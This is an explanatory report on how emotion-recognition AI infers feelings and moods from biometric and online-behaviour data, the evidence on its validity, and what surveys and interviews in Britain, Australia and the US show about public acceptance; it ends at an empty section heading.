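# Public acceptance of AI systems that recognise emotions and moods from biometric and online-behaviour data

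## How computers infer emotions and moods, and what acceptance means

An emotion recognition system, also called emotion AI or emotional AI, is software that its makers say can infer a person's emotion or mood from data about that person. *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Stark and Hoey, 2021) traces the technology's current form largely to Rosalind Picard of MIT, whose book *Affective Computing* treated signals that a computer could process, such as heart rate and blood flow, as stand-ins for feelings. *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies* (Katirai, 2023) reviewed 43 articles and found applications in customer service, education, employment, health care, insurance, policing, marketing and transport. Researchers have asked the public about many of these uses in surveys, experiments and interviews, but the results are hard to interpret without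 some idea of what the software does, how well it works and what a person who "accepts" it has agreed to.

Emotion has no settled definition. *From seeing to showing*, a 2026 paper on the neuroscience of emotion production, uses a working definition of emotion as a functional state that events cause and that in turn produces behaviour. The difference between emotion and mood matters more for judging these systems. An emotion is short and usually about something, as when a commuter gets angry at a cancelled train. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything. The same commuter may feel low for three weeks and be unable to name a reason. A single photograph might give some evidence of the anger but hardly any of the low mood, so a system that infers mood needs many observations over time.

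These systems use two broad kinds of data. Biometric data are measurements of the body or its behaviour, such as facial movement, voice, heart rate or gait. Online-behaviour data are traces of what people do online, such as posts, messages, clicks, and listening and viewing histories. A voice message is arguably both. Stark and Hoey call all of it proxy data, because it stands in for a feeling that no instrument records directly. The data subject is the person whose emotions the system infers. The deploying organisation runs the system or receives its results, and may be, for example, an employer, hospital or platform.

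### From a recorded signal to a decision

An inference passes through four steps, whatever the data. Someone records a signal. Software extracts features, the measurable details that a model needs. The model, trained on labelled examples, turns these features into a label or a score. An organisation then acts on the result.

Advertising screens in the São Paulo metro are an example of how software processes biometric data. In 2018 ViaQuatro, which runs Line 4, installed screens with cameras in seven stations. The cameras filmed people who looked at the adverts. Software from AdMobilize checked whether and where an image contained a face, a step called face detection. It then sorted the face into predefined categories, according to Access Now, a digital-rights organisation that gave an expert opinion in the lawsuit that followed.

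Companies seldom publish how that sorting step works. *The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026), which documents an art installation about misread faces, describes a common three-layer design. The bottom layer is the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman considered universal: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. The middle layer is the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each visible muscle movement. Action unit 6, for example, is a raised cheek, and action unit 12 is a pulled lip corner. The top layer is a model trained to detect those units and output an emotion word with a confidence score, so units 6 and 12 together might produce "happiness, 0.87". Many systems don't use action units. Their engineers take a network that can already locate facial landmarks and tune it on photographs that people have labelled with emotion words.

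The São Paulo software used four labels (happy, unsatisfied, surprised and neutral), according to the technology news site The Sociable. It also estimated age and gender. In a launch report in METRO Magazine, AdMobilize's chief executive promised that the operator would receive viewer counts and viewers' emotional responses. ViaQuatro could then use these results to personalise later adverts, according to Access Now. Broox, which sells a similar product, illustrates its output with a man whom the software lists as old, 100% attentive and happy.

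Passengers could not opt out. Idec, a Brazilian consumer-protection institute, sued in 2018. The trial judge, in a district court of the São Paulo Court of Appeals (2021), recorded the operator's defence that the system detected faces and expressions without recognising anyone, stored no images and was used only for statistics. Access Now answered that sorting faces by emotion, age or gender already processes biometric data, even if no one is identified. Idec won at trial and again on appeal, and in May 2023 the appeal judges raised the penalty to 500,000 reais. Comparable screens are still on sale. EasySignage's sales page *AI Digital Signage for DOOH Advertising* (DOOH stands for digital out-of-home) advertises detection of age, gender and emotion from up to six metres away.

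A social network that wants to find users who may be struggling can follow the same route with their posts. A language model converts each post into a long list of numbers that reflect the words and their context, and a classifier assigns emotions to the post, perhaps sadness and disappointment. To infer mood, the network has to combine these results over time. It might count the share of sad posts over four weeks, compare it with the same user's earlier months, and flag anyone above a threshold. It could then show the user a helpline number, alert a moderator or change the adverts that the user sees. The network chooses the threshold, and a low one catches more people in distress but also flags more people who are fine.

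### Why researchers dispute the results

A system is valid if it measures what its makers claim it measures. The modern dispute over the validity of emotion recognition began with facial expressions. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for what they called the common view, that a smile shows happiness, a scowl shows anger, and so on for Ekman's other categories. They asked how often people who feel an emotion make the expected face (reliability), whether they make that face only when they feel that emotion (specificity), and whether the pattern holds across people, situations and cultures.

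A meta-analysis pooled results from 47 studies with 3,599 participants to test reliability, or how consistently an emotion comes with its expected facial expression. The average correlation between the two was .32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The expected expression appeared in about 19% of emotional episodes. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but far too rarely for a camera to identify anyone's emotion from their face. Most of the studies did not report specificity, or whether an expression appears only with its expected emotion.

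That gap is serious because an emotion recognition system infers the feeling from the signal. Suppose 500 of a network's 10,000 users are in a low mood, and its classifier flags 80% of them but also 10% of everyone else. It flags 400 people correctly and 950 wrongly, so fewer than one flag in three is right, although the company could truthfully advertise an 80% detection rate.

There is no objective measure of emotion against which to check the software. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily measure that reliably tells one emotion from another; in anger, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore have to compare the software's output with either what people report feeling or what observers think they see, and the high accuracy scores tend to come from comparisons with observers. According to *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), face models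 reach up to 96.8% accuracy, but they are trained and tested on images that show either a textbook expression or a neutral face, and textbook expressions are rare in daily life. Barrett and colleagues concluded that attempts to "read out" inner states from facial movements alone are "at best incomplete, and at worst entirely lack validity".

The software has improved a good deal in the seven years since then, but its readings still differ from what people say they felt, by an amount that depends on the emotion. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, showed video clips to Korean adults, scored the faces of 148 of them with the commercial program iMotions and asked how they had felt. Scores and reports correlated at .43 for joy, .28 for anxiety and .14 for sadness, and the last of these could be due to chance. While cleaning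 the data, the team found that the software had registered sadness because of eyebrow shape or make-up, and fear because of naturally large eyes. The volunteers were alone with a webcam, in better conditions than any metro platform offers. Being alone may also have made their expressions weaker. In one study that Barrett and colleagues cite, only 8 of 55 winning judo fighters gave a full smile, and all 8 did so while interacting with other people.

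Other recent papers also report limits to recognising emotions from faces. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* (2025) cites an earlier test in which the program AFFDEX recognised 91% of happy expressions, 35% of sad ones and 1% of fearful ones. In an experiment with 40 viewers, *Visual Harmony and Complexity Shape Subjective Judgments More than Detectable Overt Attention* (2026) found no reliable relation between facial-coding scores and how pleasant people found the images, which is roughly what an advertiser would want to know. *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) presents a new method for recognising emotion from faces, but includes a warning that expressions are "not a reliable or universal proxy" for inner states.

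Some researchers are more hopeful about faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions from North America, Europe and Japan and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, asked 163 young Dutch speakers to recount moments of 22 positive emotions on camera. Nine of the emotions had their own facial pattern, eight shared patterns in pairs and five had none. Faces therefore carry more information than the six-category scheme allows for. But these patterns emerge when researchers pool thousands of clips, and in the Dutch study each participant had picked out the few seconds in which they thought the feeling showed most. A system using a camera above a platform has to infer emotion from one face at an arbitrary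 moment.

Labels are a problem for systems that infer emotions from voice and text, because most training data are labelled by outsiders who record what they think the person felt. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on outsiders' labels for speech and tested them against speakers' own reports. One audio model's ratings of how calm or excited the speaker was agreed with outside listeners at .48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but with the speakers themselves at only .03. Agreement with speakers on how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was reached about .3. That agreement rose to between .6 and .8 when the speaker was discussing something personally important, though another language model had judged which passages those were.

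The best evidence on online behaviour comes from people who label their own posts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 American social media users mark the emotions in 729 posts they had written. Five 2024-generation language models scored .40 at recovering those labels on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false emotions. Human readers scored .32 if they shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and .28 if they differed on at least two of these. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, collected 7,200 posts that combined text with images. On a subset that readers also labelled, readers and models both scored around .5 overall and about .6 on sadness, which was easier than most emotions. Readers agreed with one another more than with the writers, so a consensus among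 readers can be wrong about what the writer felt. Readers did much better when they understood the event behind the post.

Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these two studies and may well score higher. But they cannot recover what a post leaves out, and the finding about events suggests that much of the shortfall comes from this missing information. Neither team tested for low mood. If a platform adds up its guesses over a month, some random errors will cancel out, but errors in the same direction will accumulate, as they might for a user whose humour is always bleak.

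The Emotional AI Lab's *What is emotional AI?* argues that how much this gap matters depends on what a system is for and whom it affects. If a system misreads a smile at a screen, somebody sees an irrelevant advert. A system that wrongly flags low mood could prompt an unwelcome call, and one that misses low mood could leave a person without help. The gap also complicates questions about acceptance, because respondents who imagine a machine that is always right are judging something different from those who imagine one that mistakes make-up for sadness.

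### What it means to accept a system

In everyday speech, people blur several different responses to a technology. Awareness is knowing that a system exists or is running nearby. Comfort is how a person feels about it, and many surveys measure it with a comfort rating, on a scale from very uncomfortable to very comfortable. Acceptance is a stated willingness to tolerate a use. Approval goes further, because the person thinks the use is good and wants it to go ahead. Use is what people do when the system is in front of them, whatever they think of it.

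The São Paulo passengers show how much these can differ. More than a million people travelled on the line every day, according to METRO Magazine, but the number of journeys past the screens was poor evidence of the screens' popularity. The operator had not told passengers clearly what the cameras did, so most could not accept or refuse them, and people who need a train will ride it anyway. An employee may agree to a voice-analysis tool because refusing looks risky, and so use it, and perhaps accept it, with very little comfort. Someone else may approve of mood scoring as a way to prevent suicide but never sign up for it. Treating tolerance in a poll as support, or a download figure as evidence of either, overstates how welcome a system is.

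People also tolerate an inference in one setting and resent it in another. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers an explanation. It holds that privacy depends on whether information flows by the norms of the setting it came from, so a flow that breaks those norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret. The theory describes a flow by five parameters: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information moves, such as confidentiality, consent or legal duty).

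| Parameter | Her friends read the post | The network scores the post and sells the score to an insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman | The network |
| Recipient | Her friends | The insurer |
| Type of information | What she chose to tell them about her week | An estimate of her mood, which she never stated |
| Transmission principle | Friends keep each other's news among themselves | The network's terms of service allow the sale |

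Only the subject stays the same. If the score had gone to a counsellor she had asked for help, the flow would be much closer to what people expect when someone confides a problem, even with the same software and post. Researchers can test this with a factorial vignette survey, in which people judge short scenarios whose details vary systematically. Changing only the recipient, from insurer to doctor, gives an estimate of how much the recipient affects people's judgements. The theory is less helpful where a practice is too new to have settled norms, as with parts of emotion recognition.

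Acceptance in this sense is an individual's response to a particular use, whereas social licence is the informal permission a community gives an activity, beyond what laws such as the EU's AI Act require, and can take back. ViaQuatro could tell the court that the public authority had authorised its advertising business, but it had not sought such permission from passengers.

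## What national surveys ask and how much acceptance they find

Researchers and regulators have surveyed national samples about emotion recognition. In Britain in 2015, about half of respondents rejected it. In Australia in 2026, 58% were uncomfortable with it. These figures don't show that opposition has risen, because the surveys asked different questions. The British respondents chose between being "OK" and "not OK" with particular products, whereas the Australians rated a use with no product, company or purpose named. The acceptance a survey finds depends on the answers it offers as well as on what people think.

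### Ways of asking

The simplest format offers two answers, OK and not OK. It comes fairly close to measuring acceptance in the sense of tolerance, since people can dislike a use and still be OK with it. But it pushes people with mixed feelings to one side, and someone furious about a camera gives the same answer as someone who would mildly prefer it weren't there.

Comfort scales measure that difference in strength. Most have five steps, and the middle one is hard to interpret. A respondent who ticks "neither" may not mind the technology, may not understand it, or may just want to finish a long questionnaire. From the same data, an analyst who counts only the comfortable answers as acceptance will publish a much lower figure than one who counts everyone who isn't uncomfortable.

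Some researchers replace the five-step scale with a slider from 0 to 100, which helps them detect small differences, such as those between two uses of the same software. An average of 50 can come from people who don't care or from people split between 0 and 100, so it means little without the spread. One person's 60 may also differ in meaning from another's.

None of these formats explains why people answer as they do. Factorial vignettes partly help, because they isolate the effect of a single detail, such as who receives the data. But respondents are judging a paragraph of text, often several in a row, and the researchers choose beforehand which details may matter.

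For *On manipulation by emotional AI*, Bakir and colleagues (2024) held discussion groups in Britain, where participants could bring up details of their own, before writing a questionnaire. Participants worried mostly about manipulation, both on social media, where they connected emotion profiling with deepfakes and conspiracy theories, and through toys that respond to a child's face and voice. The team then surveyed a national sample, and large majorities expressed concern. The groups alone could not have shown this, because discussion groups are too small to give a national percentage and participants influence one another.

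Wording can affect answers in every format. In 2015 Andrew McStay, a professor at Bangor University, asked Britons about adverts with "cameras that scan onlookers' faces to work out our emotions". Respondents who took this literally were judging a camera that works. The question also said that the advert would change itself "to be more appealing" and mentioned no drawback, though "scan" may have sounded sinister. *Emotional AI Survey, UK* (McStay, Bakir and colleagues, 2023), which asked about ten uses in 2022, instead described technologies that "try to measure and understand emotions", which leaves open whether they succeed. These surveys can't show how much such phrases affected the answers, because the uses changed along with the wording.

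Most respondents also know very little about the subject. Xingyu Li, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech who studies the technology, said in 2025 that people know about search algorithms and ChatGPT but "very few people know about emotion AI". Yet only about a tenth of McStay's respondents chose "don't know", so many of the others must have formed their opinion while reading two or three sentences. Such an opinion is still useful because it resembles the first reaction that a deploying organisation would meet, but it could easily change as the person learns more. The question is also hypothetical, since nobody loses a job, gets a discount or receives timely help because of their answer.

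Survey results also depend on who answers. Many polling companies use online panels of volunteers who take surveys in return for small rewards. The companies set quotas and weight the results so that the sample matches the country on age, sex and region. Weighting cannot correct for whatever made these people join a panel, and people who take surveys online for rewards may be more relaxed than others about data. Probability-based panels avoid much of this problem by inviting people selected at random. McStay (2020) points out in *Emotional AI, soft biometrics and the surveillance of emotional life* that online surveys have an advantage on subjects like privacy, because respondents feel less pressure to give a respectable answer when no interviewer is listening.

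### Two British surveys, 2015 and 2020

McStay's first survey went out in November 2015. The polling company ICM Unlimited ran it online with 2,068 people across Great Britain, as part of an omnibus, a questionnaire that covers many unrelated subjects for different clients. McStay contributed five questions, and each described one use:

- companies that study the faces and brand logos in pictures people post on social media;
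- outdoor adverts that watch onlookers' faces and alter themselves;
- games that track players' eyes, heart rate and breathing;
- films that change their story according to the viewer's face;
- phones that respond to the emotion in a voice.

All of these had some basis in reality. That same year the advertising agency M&C Saatchi tested a poster in London that used hidden cameras to sort faces into happy, sad and neutral, and replaced the parts of the advert that people did not like. The poster advertised a fictional coffee brand because clients would not want their names on "spooky" advertising, the agency's chief innovation officer told McStay (2016) for *Empathic media and advertising*.

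For each use, respondents could say they were not OK with it, were OK with it as long as nobody could identify them, were OK with it even if the company linked the data to personal information about them, or did not know. Averaged over the five questions, 50.6% were not OK, 30.6% were OK if unidentified, 8.2% were OK even if identified and 10.4% did not know. McStay gave these figures in *Tech firms want to detect your emotions and expressions* (2017), an article republished by LSE Business Review. The 2020 paper gives 30.7% and 8.3% for the two OK answers because of rounding.

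The article describes the 50.6% as people who are not OK with "any form" of the technology, but the figure is an average across five questions. It means that respondents rejected about two and a half of the five uses on average. The figure would be the same if half the sample had rejected all five and the other half none, or if everyone had rejected two or three. The share who rejected every use can't be higher than 50.6% and may be a good deal lower. The average does represent the individual uses well, since McStay found that answers hardly varied from one to another.

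The 2020 paper's overall table has a small error. It prints numbers of people beside percentages averaged over all five questions, but the two don't match, since 1,028 of 2,068 is 49.7%, not 50.6%. The same headcounts appear in McStay's 2016 paper as the answers to the question on outdoor adverts alone, where 50% were not OK, 33% were OK if unidentified, 8% were OK if identified and 9% did not know. The error doesn't change the conclusions, but the 1,028 people were objecting to emotion recognition in outdoor adverts, not to emotion recognition in general.

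The sample size has also caused some confusion, because the 2022 survey of ten uses had 2,068 respondents too. The two surveys are separate. ICM did the fieldwork for the later one between 29 June and 1 July 2022, six years after McStay published the figure of 2,068 for the first. Both times the questions went into ICM's online omnibus survey, and ICM may well aim for about the same number of respondents each time.

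The survey had 2,068 respondents, so the margin of error around 50.6% is a little over two points either way, before any allowance for weighting. The result therefore supports "about half" but not "more than half".

Across the two OK answers, 38.8% of respondents accepted emotion recognition, but 79% of that group (30.6% of all respondents) accepted it only if they stayed anonymous. Only 8.2% of respondents, about one in twelve, accepted it without that condition. The youngest adults were much more open to the technology than the oldest, with 31.4% of those aged 18 to 24 saying they were not OK with it, against 66.3% of those over 65. Even so, only 13.7% of the young group would let a company link the data to them.

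The anonymity condition in McStay's survey required that nobody could connect the data with the respondent through an email address, a phone number or "any other possible means". Whether a company can keep such a promise is disputed. A European Commission official told McStay that a system which stores no picture and cannot link a scan back to a person falls outside the rules on personal data and needs no consent. Ashley Roughton, a partner at a London law firm, thought consent was always necessary "because identification is always possible". He argued that a poster at a bus stop might scan one person all day, and that companies can combine harmless-looking data sets until a name emerges. If Roughton is right, the three in ten who said OK on condition of anonymity had set a condition that no company could reliably meet. Even if the official is right, half of McStay's respondents would still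 have objected to ViaQuatro's screens in São Paulo, which the company defended by saying they recognised nobody.

The list of answers also had no option for people who would agree if the company asked them first. Some of them probably chose "not OK" and others the anonymous option, so the survey can't separate objections to the technology from objections to its use without permission. The omission matters because people from both companies and privacy groups repeatedly brought up opt-in consent in McStay's interviews for the 2020 paper.

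McStay's next national survey, in 2020, covered schools, workplaces, cars, political adverts on social media, and adverts that respond to the viewer's body. In *Hello Automated Empathy* (2021), an article on the site Technology and Society, McStay reports that 66% flatly rejected the use of emotion data for political advertising and 58% flatly rejected tracking employees through emails, cameras and voice. Around 58% also rejected each of the other uses.

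These figures are mostly not comparable with the 50.6% of 2015, so they don't reliably show that opposition grew by seven points or more in five years. The 2020 survey dropped games and films with a changing plot and added political persuasion and monitoring by an employer, so its figures might have been higher even if views had not changed. Both surveys asked about adverts that respond to the viewer, which could show a trend, but the article gives no separate percentage for them. It also omits the sample size and the wording of the questions. The 2020 survey does show that about half or more of respondents refused each use outright, even in cars, where makers present the technology as a way to prevent accidents.

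### Australia in 2023 and 2026

Australia offers a better measure of change because its privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), repeated the same question. The *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2023* (2023) and the *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey (ACAPS) 2026* (2026) both asked how comfortable people were with biometric analysis for four purposes, including "to identify how a person is feeling or their emotional state". The 2023 questionnaire explained that biometric analysis uses techniques like AI to make "assumptions or predictions" about a person from biometric data, such as fingerprints, faces, voices, DNA, gait and typing patterns.

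| Purpose of the biometric analysis | Uncomfortable, 2023 | Uncomfortable, 2026 | Comfortable, 2023 | Comfortable, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determine health or disease status | 34% | 39% | 45% | 38% |
| Estimate age, sex, gender or ethnicity | 38% | 51% | 36% | 25% |
| Identify behaviour that may predict what a person will do | 44% | 55% | 29% | 21% |
| Identify feelings or emotional state | 51% | 58% | 27% | 18% |

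Emotion recognition drew the most discomfort in both years. In 2026, 30% of respondents were very uncomfortable with it and 3% were very comfortable. The share of Australians who accept it is 18% if people who were neither comfortable nor uncomfortable are left out, and 42% if they are included. The higher figure is close to the 39% of Britons who gave one of the two OK answers in 2015. This may be a coincidence, but it fits the idea that many people put up with a technology without feeling comfortable about it.

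Privacy alone does not seem to explain why people object to biometric analysis, because health drew the least objection of the OAIC's four items, although it is among the most private kinds of information. Respondents may have pictured a doctor and a benefit to themselves when they read "health or disease status", and found it harder to picture either when they read "emotional state". None of the four items mentions a doctor, employer or company, so respondents had to imagine the setting. The OAIC's separate questions on trust found much more confidence in public bodies than in businesses, which suggests that the setting they imagined affected their answers.

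Discomfort with the emotion item rose by seven points, from 51% of 1,653 people to 58% of 1,504. Chance could account for some of that rise. The standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 3.5 points either way. Allowing for random sampling error alone, the true increase was probably between 3.5 and 10.5 points.

That calculation treats both surveys as simple random samples, which they were not. Weighting widens the margin of error, but a seven-point rise would stay statistically significant unless weighting cut the effective size of both samples to about a quarter, which is unlikely. A more serious worry is that the OAIC changed its source of respondents. In 2023 it used an online research panel. In 2026, according to its account of the survey's methods, it used Life in Australia, a probability-based panel, and interviewed a small number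 of people by telephone. If members of the 2023 panel were unusually relaxed about technology, part of the apparent rise comes from the better sample rather than a change in opinion. Standard errors don't account for this kind of bias.

Some real increase in discomfort with emotion recognition seems likely, though its size is uncertain. Between the two surveys, comfort with using biometrics on personal devices, such as to unlock a phone, rose from 55% to 61%, and comfort with their use at passport control barely moved, from 67% to 65%. If the 2026 sample were simply warier of all biometrics, comfort should have fallen clearly for both.

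Australians seem to have become more suspicious of drawing conclusions from people's bodies in general, not just of emotion recognition. Discomfort with emotion recognition rose by seven points, less than discomfort with estimating age, sex, gender or ethnicity (13 points) or predicting behaviour (11 points). Emotion recognition still caused more discomfort than predicting behaviour in 2026, but the gap had narrowed from seven points in 2023 to three. The OAIC mentions data breaches and the rapid spread of AI between the surveys, but it did not test whether either caused the change.

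### Other recent surveys

Few other national surveys ask about emotion. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 11,004 adults (a figure reported by McKnight's Senior Living) whether they favoured or opposed various uses of face recognition by employers. Seven in ten opposed its use to analyse employees' facial expressions and 9% favoured it. Favouring a practice is a stricter test than being OK with it, so the 9% is not comparable with McStay's 38.8%. The fifth or so who took neither side may include many who would tolerate the practice. Pew also asked about accuracy, which McStay's first survey and the Australian one did not, and a majority expected the software to misread expressions. Many of the Americans who opposed its use were therefore judging software they expected to make mistakes.

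In 2025 a University of Michigan team published a survey that asked a diverse sample of Americans to rate their comfort with uses of emotion-recognition AI ranging from health care to children's toys. *Feeling unheard* (2025), from the university's School of Information, reports discomfort across these uses, with the most among minorities and people with disabilities.

Recent European data covers attitudes to AI more generally. Between 2024 and 2025 the European Social Survey ran five rounds of questions in 11 countries through its CRONOS-3 panel, which people could answer online or on paper. CESSDA, a consortium of European social science data archives, reports that a clear majority felt uncomfortable with AI in the workplace. These respondents cannot safely be counted as opponents of emotion recognition, because AI at work might mean a program that drafts emails or one that scores faces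 in meetings, and people could object much more strongly to the second. Equally, people in a country that generally favours AI might still refuse to have their moods measured. The Australian series remains the best evidence of how opinion on emotion recognition has changed in one country.

These surveys also do not separate emotion from mood. McStay's question about voice mentions "moods and emotions" together, and the Australian item covers how a person "is feeling", which might mean brief irritation or a month of low mood. Someone might not mind a camera that registers a smile but object strongly to a network that infers from weeks of observation that they are depressed. The national figures cannot show whether acceptance differs in this way.

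### Whether people do as they say

Yvonne O'Brien of the advertising group Havas told McStay that she was sceptical about privacy concerns because people keep using services, such as social media, that critics call invasive. On this view, surveys like these mostly record what people feel they ought to object to, while their behaviour shows what they really accept.

In the OAIC's 2023 survey, 70% of respondents said that privacy was very or extremely important when they chose a product or service. Only 13% said they always or often avoided a provider, website or device because of privacy concerns, and 10% said they always or often paid more for better privacy. These figures concern privacy in general. Because the behaviour is self-reported, the true gap between stated concern and behaviour could be wider.

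But O'Brien's argument works only if people could have done otherwise, and many feel that they couldn't. In the OAIC's 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that consent to the use of their data rarely or never feels like a real choice, and 52% agreed that they accept sharing personal information because they would otherwise miss out on essential services or opportunities. If a person in that position keeps an account with a network that scores moods, this shows that they find the account worth having, but it doesn't show whether they accept the scoring.

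In 2023 the OAIC asked Australians how they would react if an organisation lost control of their data in a breach. Among those who had not been through a breach in the past year, 56% said they would close the account or stop using the service, compared with 36% of those who had. People who had been through a breach were more likely to say they would wait for the organisation to contact them and follow its instructions, 44% against 23%. People may overestimate how firmly they will act until they face the inconvenience of acting. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since adults under 25 were the least likely to have had a breach, and both groups were describing an imagined breach. Still, the 20-point gap suggests caution about survey respondents who say they would boycott a shop with emotion-reading cameras.

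The same gap could run in the other direction for emotion recognition, because people who encounter the technology may find it worse than they imagined. In *Reflective Design for Informal Participatory Algorithm Auditing*, Howell, Hartsoe and colleagues at Georgia Tech had participants use a simple web form for about a week to reflect on emotion AI in their daily lives, then interviewed them. Participants criticised the technology, suggested reasons for its mistakes and noticed patterns in how it misclassified people.

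In 2025 Noura Howell's group took a working emotion AI system to workshops across Atlanta. Most commercial systems are proprietary, so Xingyu Li and a colleague, Zhiming Dai, built their own from a widely used set of labelled face photographs. Participants tried it on their own faces. For one expression Li made in a demonstration, it returned 82.35% surprise, 11.42% disgust, 6.1% neutral and 0.13% happy. Participants then answered questions and used drawing tools or clay to make a design showing how they imagined the future of emotion AI.

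When Georgia Tech described the workshops in July 2025, Li and a fellow student, Alexandra Teixeira Riggs, were still analysing the results but already saw common themes. Many participants disputed that anyone can infer an emotion from an expression alone. Others pointed out that the proper way to show a feeling varies with culture, age and occasion, and Riggs added that people in a job interview put on some emotions and hide others. The participants had no training in psychology but raised much the same objections as the scientists who reviewed the evidence on faces. Survey respondents who read one sentence about cameras that "work out our emotions" don't get the same chance to think the idea through.

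If this result held in general, it would mean that surveys overstate acceptance by letting people imagine a machine that works. The workshops can't establish that yet. People who volunteer to try emotion AI are probably more curious or more critical than most, and the designers partly invited criticism by setting out to encourage reflection. A company demonstrating a game that gets harder when the player looks bored might leave visitors delighted. Georgia Tech's account also doesn't compare participants' views before and after they tried the system, so it can't show how many changed their minds, or in which direction.

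## Reading online behaviour compared with reading the face, voice and body

The Atlanta workshops, Pew's poll and the Australian surveys all concerned faces or other biometric data. A social network that scores posts instead analyses words and pictures that people chose to publish. According to the theory of contextual integrity, people may not mind this any less, because the network learns of their feelings on different terms from the friends they told. Interviews with social media users fit this theory better than the view that people care less about the analysis of feelings they have already shared.

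### Posts written for friends

For *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, Andalibi and Buss (2020) interviewed 13 American adults for an average of 106 minutes each. They chose people who had posted in the past year about both a good experience, such as a new job, and a bad one, such as a breakup. Each participant recalled such experiences and imagined that the social media site had used software to work out how they felt. The participants were used to sharing feelings online, so general reticence doesn't explain their objections to this.

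Most participants found the idea invasive and sometimes frightening, and one compared emotional data to a therapist's notes. A 22-year-old man objected that nobody had asked his permission. Another participant disliked the thought of a site "trying to understand you like a person" because they had no control over it. Users can't correct the software's misunderstandings as they could a friend's, because they don't know what it has concluded.

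For some participants, the purpose decided whether the inference was acceptable. Others found the inference itself intrusive, whatever the network's purpose. Some people were even more uneasy about predictions. A 23-year-old woman said she would be fine with software that detected her feelings, as long as it didn't predict how she would feel in future.

A 58-year-old woman with depression feared that a network would notice she was low, see that she was drawn to gloomy articles and show her more of them, which would make her worse. She suspected that this was already happening to some extent. This harm would come through her own feed, even if no one else saw what the network had detected.

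Four of the 13 were not entirely uncomfortable. One said that society makes assumptions about people all the time. Another, a 52-year-old woman, said it didn't bother her because she posted nothing radical. But she also compared emotion detection to having cameras inside the house. She said she would be upset to find out about it later, but fine with it if the company asked her permission and explained the purpose beforehand. McStay's 2015 survey had no answer option that fit her view.

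Many participants said that they would post less, write more vaguely or leave altogether if they knew a network was inferring their emotions. Andalibi and Buss treat these answers as signs of what people value and not as forecasts, which is wise because privacy worries seldom change what people do. People can censor their posts more easily than they can hide their faces in public, but doing so also keeps those posts from the friends they were meant for. Andalibi and Buss note that people who depend on social media for support, especially marginalised people who may not find it elsewhere, would lose the most by going quiet.

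The interviews are good evidence of people's reasons, but they are a poor guide to how common each reason is. Nine of the 13 participants were women and only one was a man, most had been to college, and the researchers recruited partly through their own social media accounts. Several already had privacy concerns.

### Whether better accuracy would win people over

People may object because the software makes mistakes. Pew's respondents and the people in the Atlanta workshops were often sceptical about reading emotions from faces, which gives this explanation some support. If doubts like these explain the opposition, it should fade as the software improves.

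*Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* (Grill and Andalibi, 2022) reanalyses the same 13 interviews, so its findings are not independent confirmation. Some participants preferred the software to fail. A 28-year-old woman said she would probably be more okay with inaccurate detection, and that accurate detection "feels bizarre". Another participant wasn't worried yet, because they thought the task was probably too hard for computers. A third said that greater accuracy would "freak me out more", although they would still feel weird about a system that was often wrong.

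The objection is that accurate software takes away people's control over who knows how they feel, which they largely keep while the software is inaccurate. One participant also feared that an accurate system could change the feelings it predicted. People who trust a forecast that they will be sad next week may become sad because of it, and the participant thought this would be especially bad for young people who are still learning to handle their emotions.

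Better accuracy therefore weakens the objection that people are wrongly labelled, but strengthens the objection that their private moods are exposed. In the earlier example, a network had 500 low-mood users among 10,000, and its classifier flagged 400 people correctly and 950 wrongly. A classifier that catches 95% of the 500 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would label 475 correctly and 95 wrongly. This spares 855 people a false label but exposes 75 more people who may have told nobody. If the network only shows a helpline number to those it flags, most people would probably call this progress. If it sells the list to an insurer, the 475 have more reason to object than before.

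Errors in reading emotions also do harm. One mother in the interviews worried that a system might take a snarky post about her child literally, and would be upset if it assigned her an intent she didn't have. Another participant imagined an "emotion of record", a feeling the machine had wrongly attributed to them that would be the only surviving evidence of how they felt. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research organisation, gives examples with more immediate consequences, in which software tags a job applicant as anxious, a student as disengaged or a protester as agitated. The applicant may never learn why they were rejected.

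Grill and Andalibi suggest inaccuracy and ambiguity as design principles that could protect people's control over what a platform knows. This works only if nobody acts on the output. Once an employer or police force does, an unreliable system no longer protects people and adds the risk that they will be punished for a feeling they never had. Their other recommendation, that platforms collect less data and ask for meaningful permission more often, protects people without that risk.

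Some participants both wanted and feared accurate detection. The woman who found it bizarre also said she would be happy with well-judged adverts. After a breakup she wouldn't mind a discount at a yoga studio, but would be "really bummed" by adverts for engagement photographers. Her earlier remark was about what the system could detect, while this one was about how it used that information. But a network can't deliberately avoid showing her the photographers' adverts without first inferring that she is heartbroken. The mother admitted that her wishes seemed contradictory, since she wanted such recommendations only when she wanted them.

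Some opposition would also probably survive any technical improvement. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, in their study of workers, suggest that some harms of emotion AI at work would persist even if its makers fixed its accuracy and bias problems. The philosophical paper *From knowing too little to knowing too much* argues that a machine with access to people's emotions can manipulate those people, because they reason partly with their emotions.

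### Systems that combine voice with online behaviour

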